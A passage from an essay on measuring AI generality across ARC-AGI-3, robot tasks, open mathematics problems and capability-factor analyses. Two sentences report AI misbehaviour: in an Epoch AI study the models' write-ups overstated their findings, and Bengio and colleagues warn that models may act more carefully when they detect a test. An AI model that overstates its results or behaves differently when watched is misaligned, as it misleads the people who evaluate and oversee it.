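| Random moves | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS, with the simulator | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

The trained network could handle level 3, which was very similar to level 2, but it did only about as well as random moves on the other two levels. Its average of about 20 is therefore misleading, because it suggests a moderate ability to handle new levels in general.

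### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known attempt to test the hardest kind of unknown task, one with new parts. It gives a player neither a simulator nor a goal. The ARC Prize Foundation also gave the private games a wider range of rules than the public games, with little overlap between the two sets of rules.

To set the human baseline, the Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person would probably fail several. The standard for each level is a player near the middle of those who finished it, such as the third best of four or five. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last is worth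 a third of the score.

Scores rose from almost nothing to near the maximum within the year. The table combines the Foundation's launch results with figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers the results of 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
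| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't specify how a harness should handle a model's memory, tools and planning. The providers' features preserve a model's internal reasoning as well as its notes, and OpenAI's version summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

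Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's near-perfect score to the harness, but the figures support only part of this claim. The memory features added about 37 points to Astra's score, while replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra added 55 points in the standard harness and 62 with the features. The second comparison is rougher because OpenAI measured Sol's higher score itself. Still, the features raised Sol's score only to 38%, so a good memory wasn't enough without a strong model.

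Whether such features count as purpose-built depends on who made them and why. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the tester reports them and the cost. By his criterion, the best scores of late 2026 belong to general models with general-purpose additions, and Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with only its own notes.

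Developers may still have trained a general model for this kind of game. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but on the private Witness games it only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Outsiders can't tell how much of the later progress came from such training. The more developers train models on games like these, the more a new ARC-AGI-3 game becomes a new combination of known parts, even if nobody outside the Foundation has seen it.

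Readers can examine the competition entries more closely, because entrants have to publish their code. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won in 2026 with 72.56% on the most closely guarded games. The runner-up was 1.4 points behind, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, and a team from NVIDIA was nearly 12 points further back.

Over about a year, Tufa Labs, one of the strongest teams, moved from a specialised system to a general one. In 2025 it won a small preview contest, scoring 12.58% with a purpose-built network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried them. For a prize earlier in the 2026 competition, the team used Qwen 3.6, a general model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download, in a light harness that let it write code. ARC Prize reports that the team found that adding hand-crafted tools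 made the results worse.

Small specialised models can still do well on the older, non-interactive ARC puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC data. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one processor. The network solved about 76% of the first set of puzzles but only about 17% of the second set, which uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the two sets. The comparison is loose, because Cognizant used public puzzles and Opus 5 may have been trained on many similar ones. Still, the small network's score fell far more on the harder set.

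General capability was expensive in these tests. Astra's best run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game. The human players received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to around $20 per game. Lowering Astra's reasoning effort didn't save money. In the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. The maximum setting cost less because Astra took fewer actions.

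### New tasks for robots

Robot makers can rarely hide a task completely, since someone usually has to demonstrate it, but they can measure how many demonstrations a robot needs. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute trained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks, then trained them further on new ones. It compared them with policies that learned each new task from scratch, in randomised trials where the testers didn't know which policy was running. In demanding conditions, the broadly trained policies needed a third to a fifth as much data for a new task.

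If a new chore takes 10 hours of demonstrations from scratch, it would take 2 to 3.3 hours with broad training, which saves about 7 to 8 hours. The total time saved would match the 1,700 hours of earlier data after roughly 210 to 255 new chores. A company that sells robots to thousands of households could easily reach that number. A factory with five fixed jobs would do better to train five specialists, unless it could buy a broadly trained policy.

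This is good evidence that broader training increases generality. But the policy that did each chore was a specialist made from a generalist, and it learned the chore only after people had identified and demonstrated it. The new tasks also reused familiar arms, cameras and ways of grasping, so they were probably new combinations of known parts.

General models can sometimes control robots without demonstrations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the simulated RoboDojo tasks, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It also outscored most systems built to control robots. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's description of a video in which robots controlled by the model unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube.

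A household robot with ten modules cannot unscrew a bottle cap if none of its modules can twist things. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Those tasks are not necessarily wholly new to it, because a model trained on many descriptions of people opening bottles has already learned which way to turn the cap.

### Open problems in mathematics and AI research

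In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts included code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project.

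A model can't have memorised solutions to open problems, because none existed. Most open problems use familiar definitions, and a solution may combine familiar techniques in a new way, so these tasks may be new combinations of known parts. A problem whose proof needed a wholly new idea would be the hardest kind of task, but it is difficult to tell from a finished proof how new its ideas were to the model.

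OpenAI hadn't released the model, so outsiders couldn't find out how good it was at anything else. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he produced while working with Claude, is better evidence about general models. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team attributes both the year's mathematical results and success in unfamiliar games to the same abilities: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. That is plausible, but describing two successes in the same way doesn't establish that they have the same cause.

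Results in AI research were much weaker. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so it was not unknown to them.

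Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI and Epoch AI counted success. OpenAI could try thousands of problems and publish the solutions that worked, while Epoch AI tested each model against a single standard. A 9% success rate is very valuable when failures do little harm and someone can identify the successes, but it is far too low for a robot that has to deal with a burst pipe on the first attempt.

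Feedback probably matters too. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics often meets both conditions. In research on training methods, each experiment takes time and money, and a small improvement may be due to chance. But two models and one method are too few to show that feedback explains the gap.

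### A common capability factor

If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, then scores on known tasks should be some guide to performance on unknown ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on a single capability number:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1 and D is 150, a model with a capability of 140 scores 27% and one with 160 scores 73%.

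Another Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), looks for the patterns that account for most of the variation in scores. The largest is a common factor, meaning that models better at one thing tend to be better at everything. The next largest separates models that are good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at images and mathematics, as Claude models were at the time, from the rest.

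Even a perfect common factor would predict only which of two models does better on a new task, not whether either is good enough. That also depends on the task's difficulty, which nobody knows before the task arrives. For example, two models with capabilities of 150 and 160 would score 95% and 98% on a task with a difficulty of 120, but both would score under 2% on a task with a difficulty of 200.

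Recent scores show how much a single number misses. Hindustan Times gives these results for general models:

| Model | Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | Business workflows (AutomationBench) | Robot control (RoboDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% | 64.9% |

Fable 5.1, Astra and Fable 5.2 rank in the same order on programming and robot control, as expected if a common factor underlies both. However, Astra beats Gemini 4 Carbon at programming but trails it by 12.5 points on business workflows, and a single capability score for each system cannot explain both results. The sizes of the gaps are also hard to predict. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by about 4 points at programming and 35 points at robot control.

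Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this unevenness "jagged" capability. When they wrote in February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A person choosing a system for unknown tasks can reasonably start with the one with the highest overall score, but shouldn't assume it will be the best, or even adequate, at any particular new task.

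The common factor in benchmark scores also depends on which systems researchers compare. Scores rise together mainly because the models on these leaderboards are generalists. Cognizant's small network matches much larger models on the first set of ARC puzzles but can't write a sentence or a program. Among such specialists, a high score on one benchmark would be almost no help in predicting scores on the others.

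### What the designers still decide

Keeping a task secret prevents builders from preparing for it, but doesn't make it a random sample of what a system will meet in use. GVGAI's designers wanted arcade games and puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted turn-based games that use no language and that people find easy. It kept only 135 games, about a third of those it had tried on people. By discarding games that its human players couldn't solve, it made sure people would do well in the comparison.

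A high score on hidden games therefore estimates how well a system will do on more games of the same sort. Suppose a system scores 0.90 on such games and 0.30 on kinds of surprise that the designers left out. If those kinds make up 40% of the surprises it meets in use, it will average 0.66 there. Testing it on another thousand games would give a more precise estimate of the 0.90 but no information about the 0.30.

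Mistakes in games also do little harm. A player in the ARC-AGI-3 study could restart a level at any time, and the worst possible result was a low score. A system can learn a great deal by trial and error in such a setting, but the same habit could be dangerous in a kitchen or a pharmacy. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a system might be more careful in a test than at work.

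A builder could better test how systems handle unknown future tasks by keeping several systems unchanged for a year, recording what users ask for in that time, and then giving every system the same requests. Neither the builder nor a test designer would have chosen the tasks. The test would still miss tasks that people have given up asking for.
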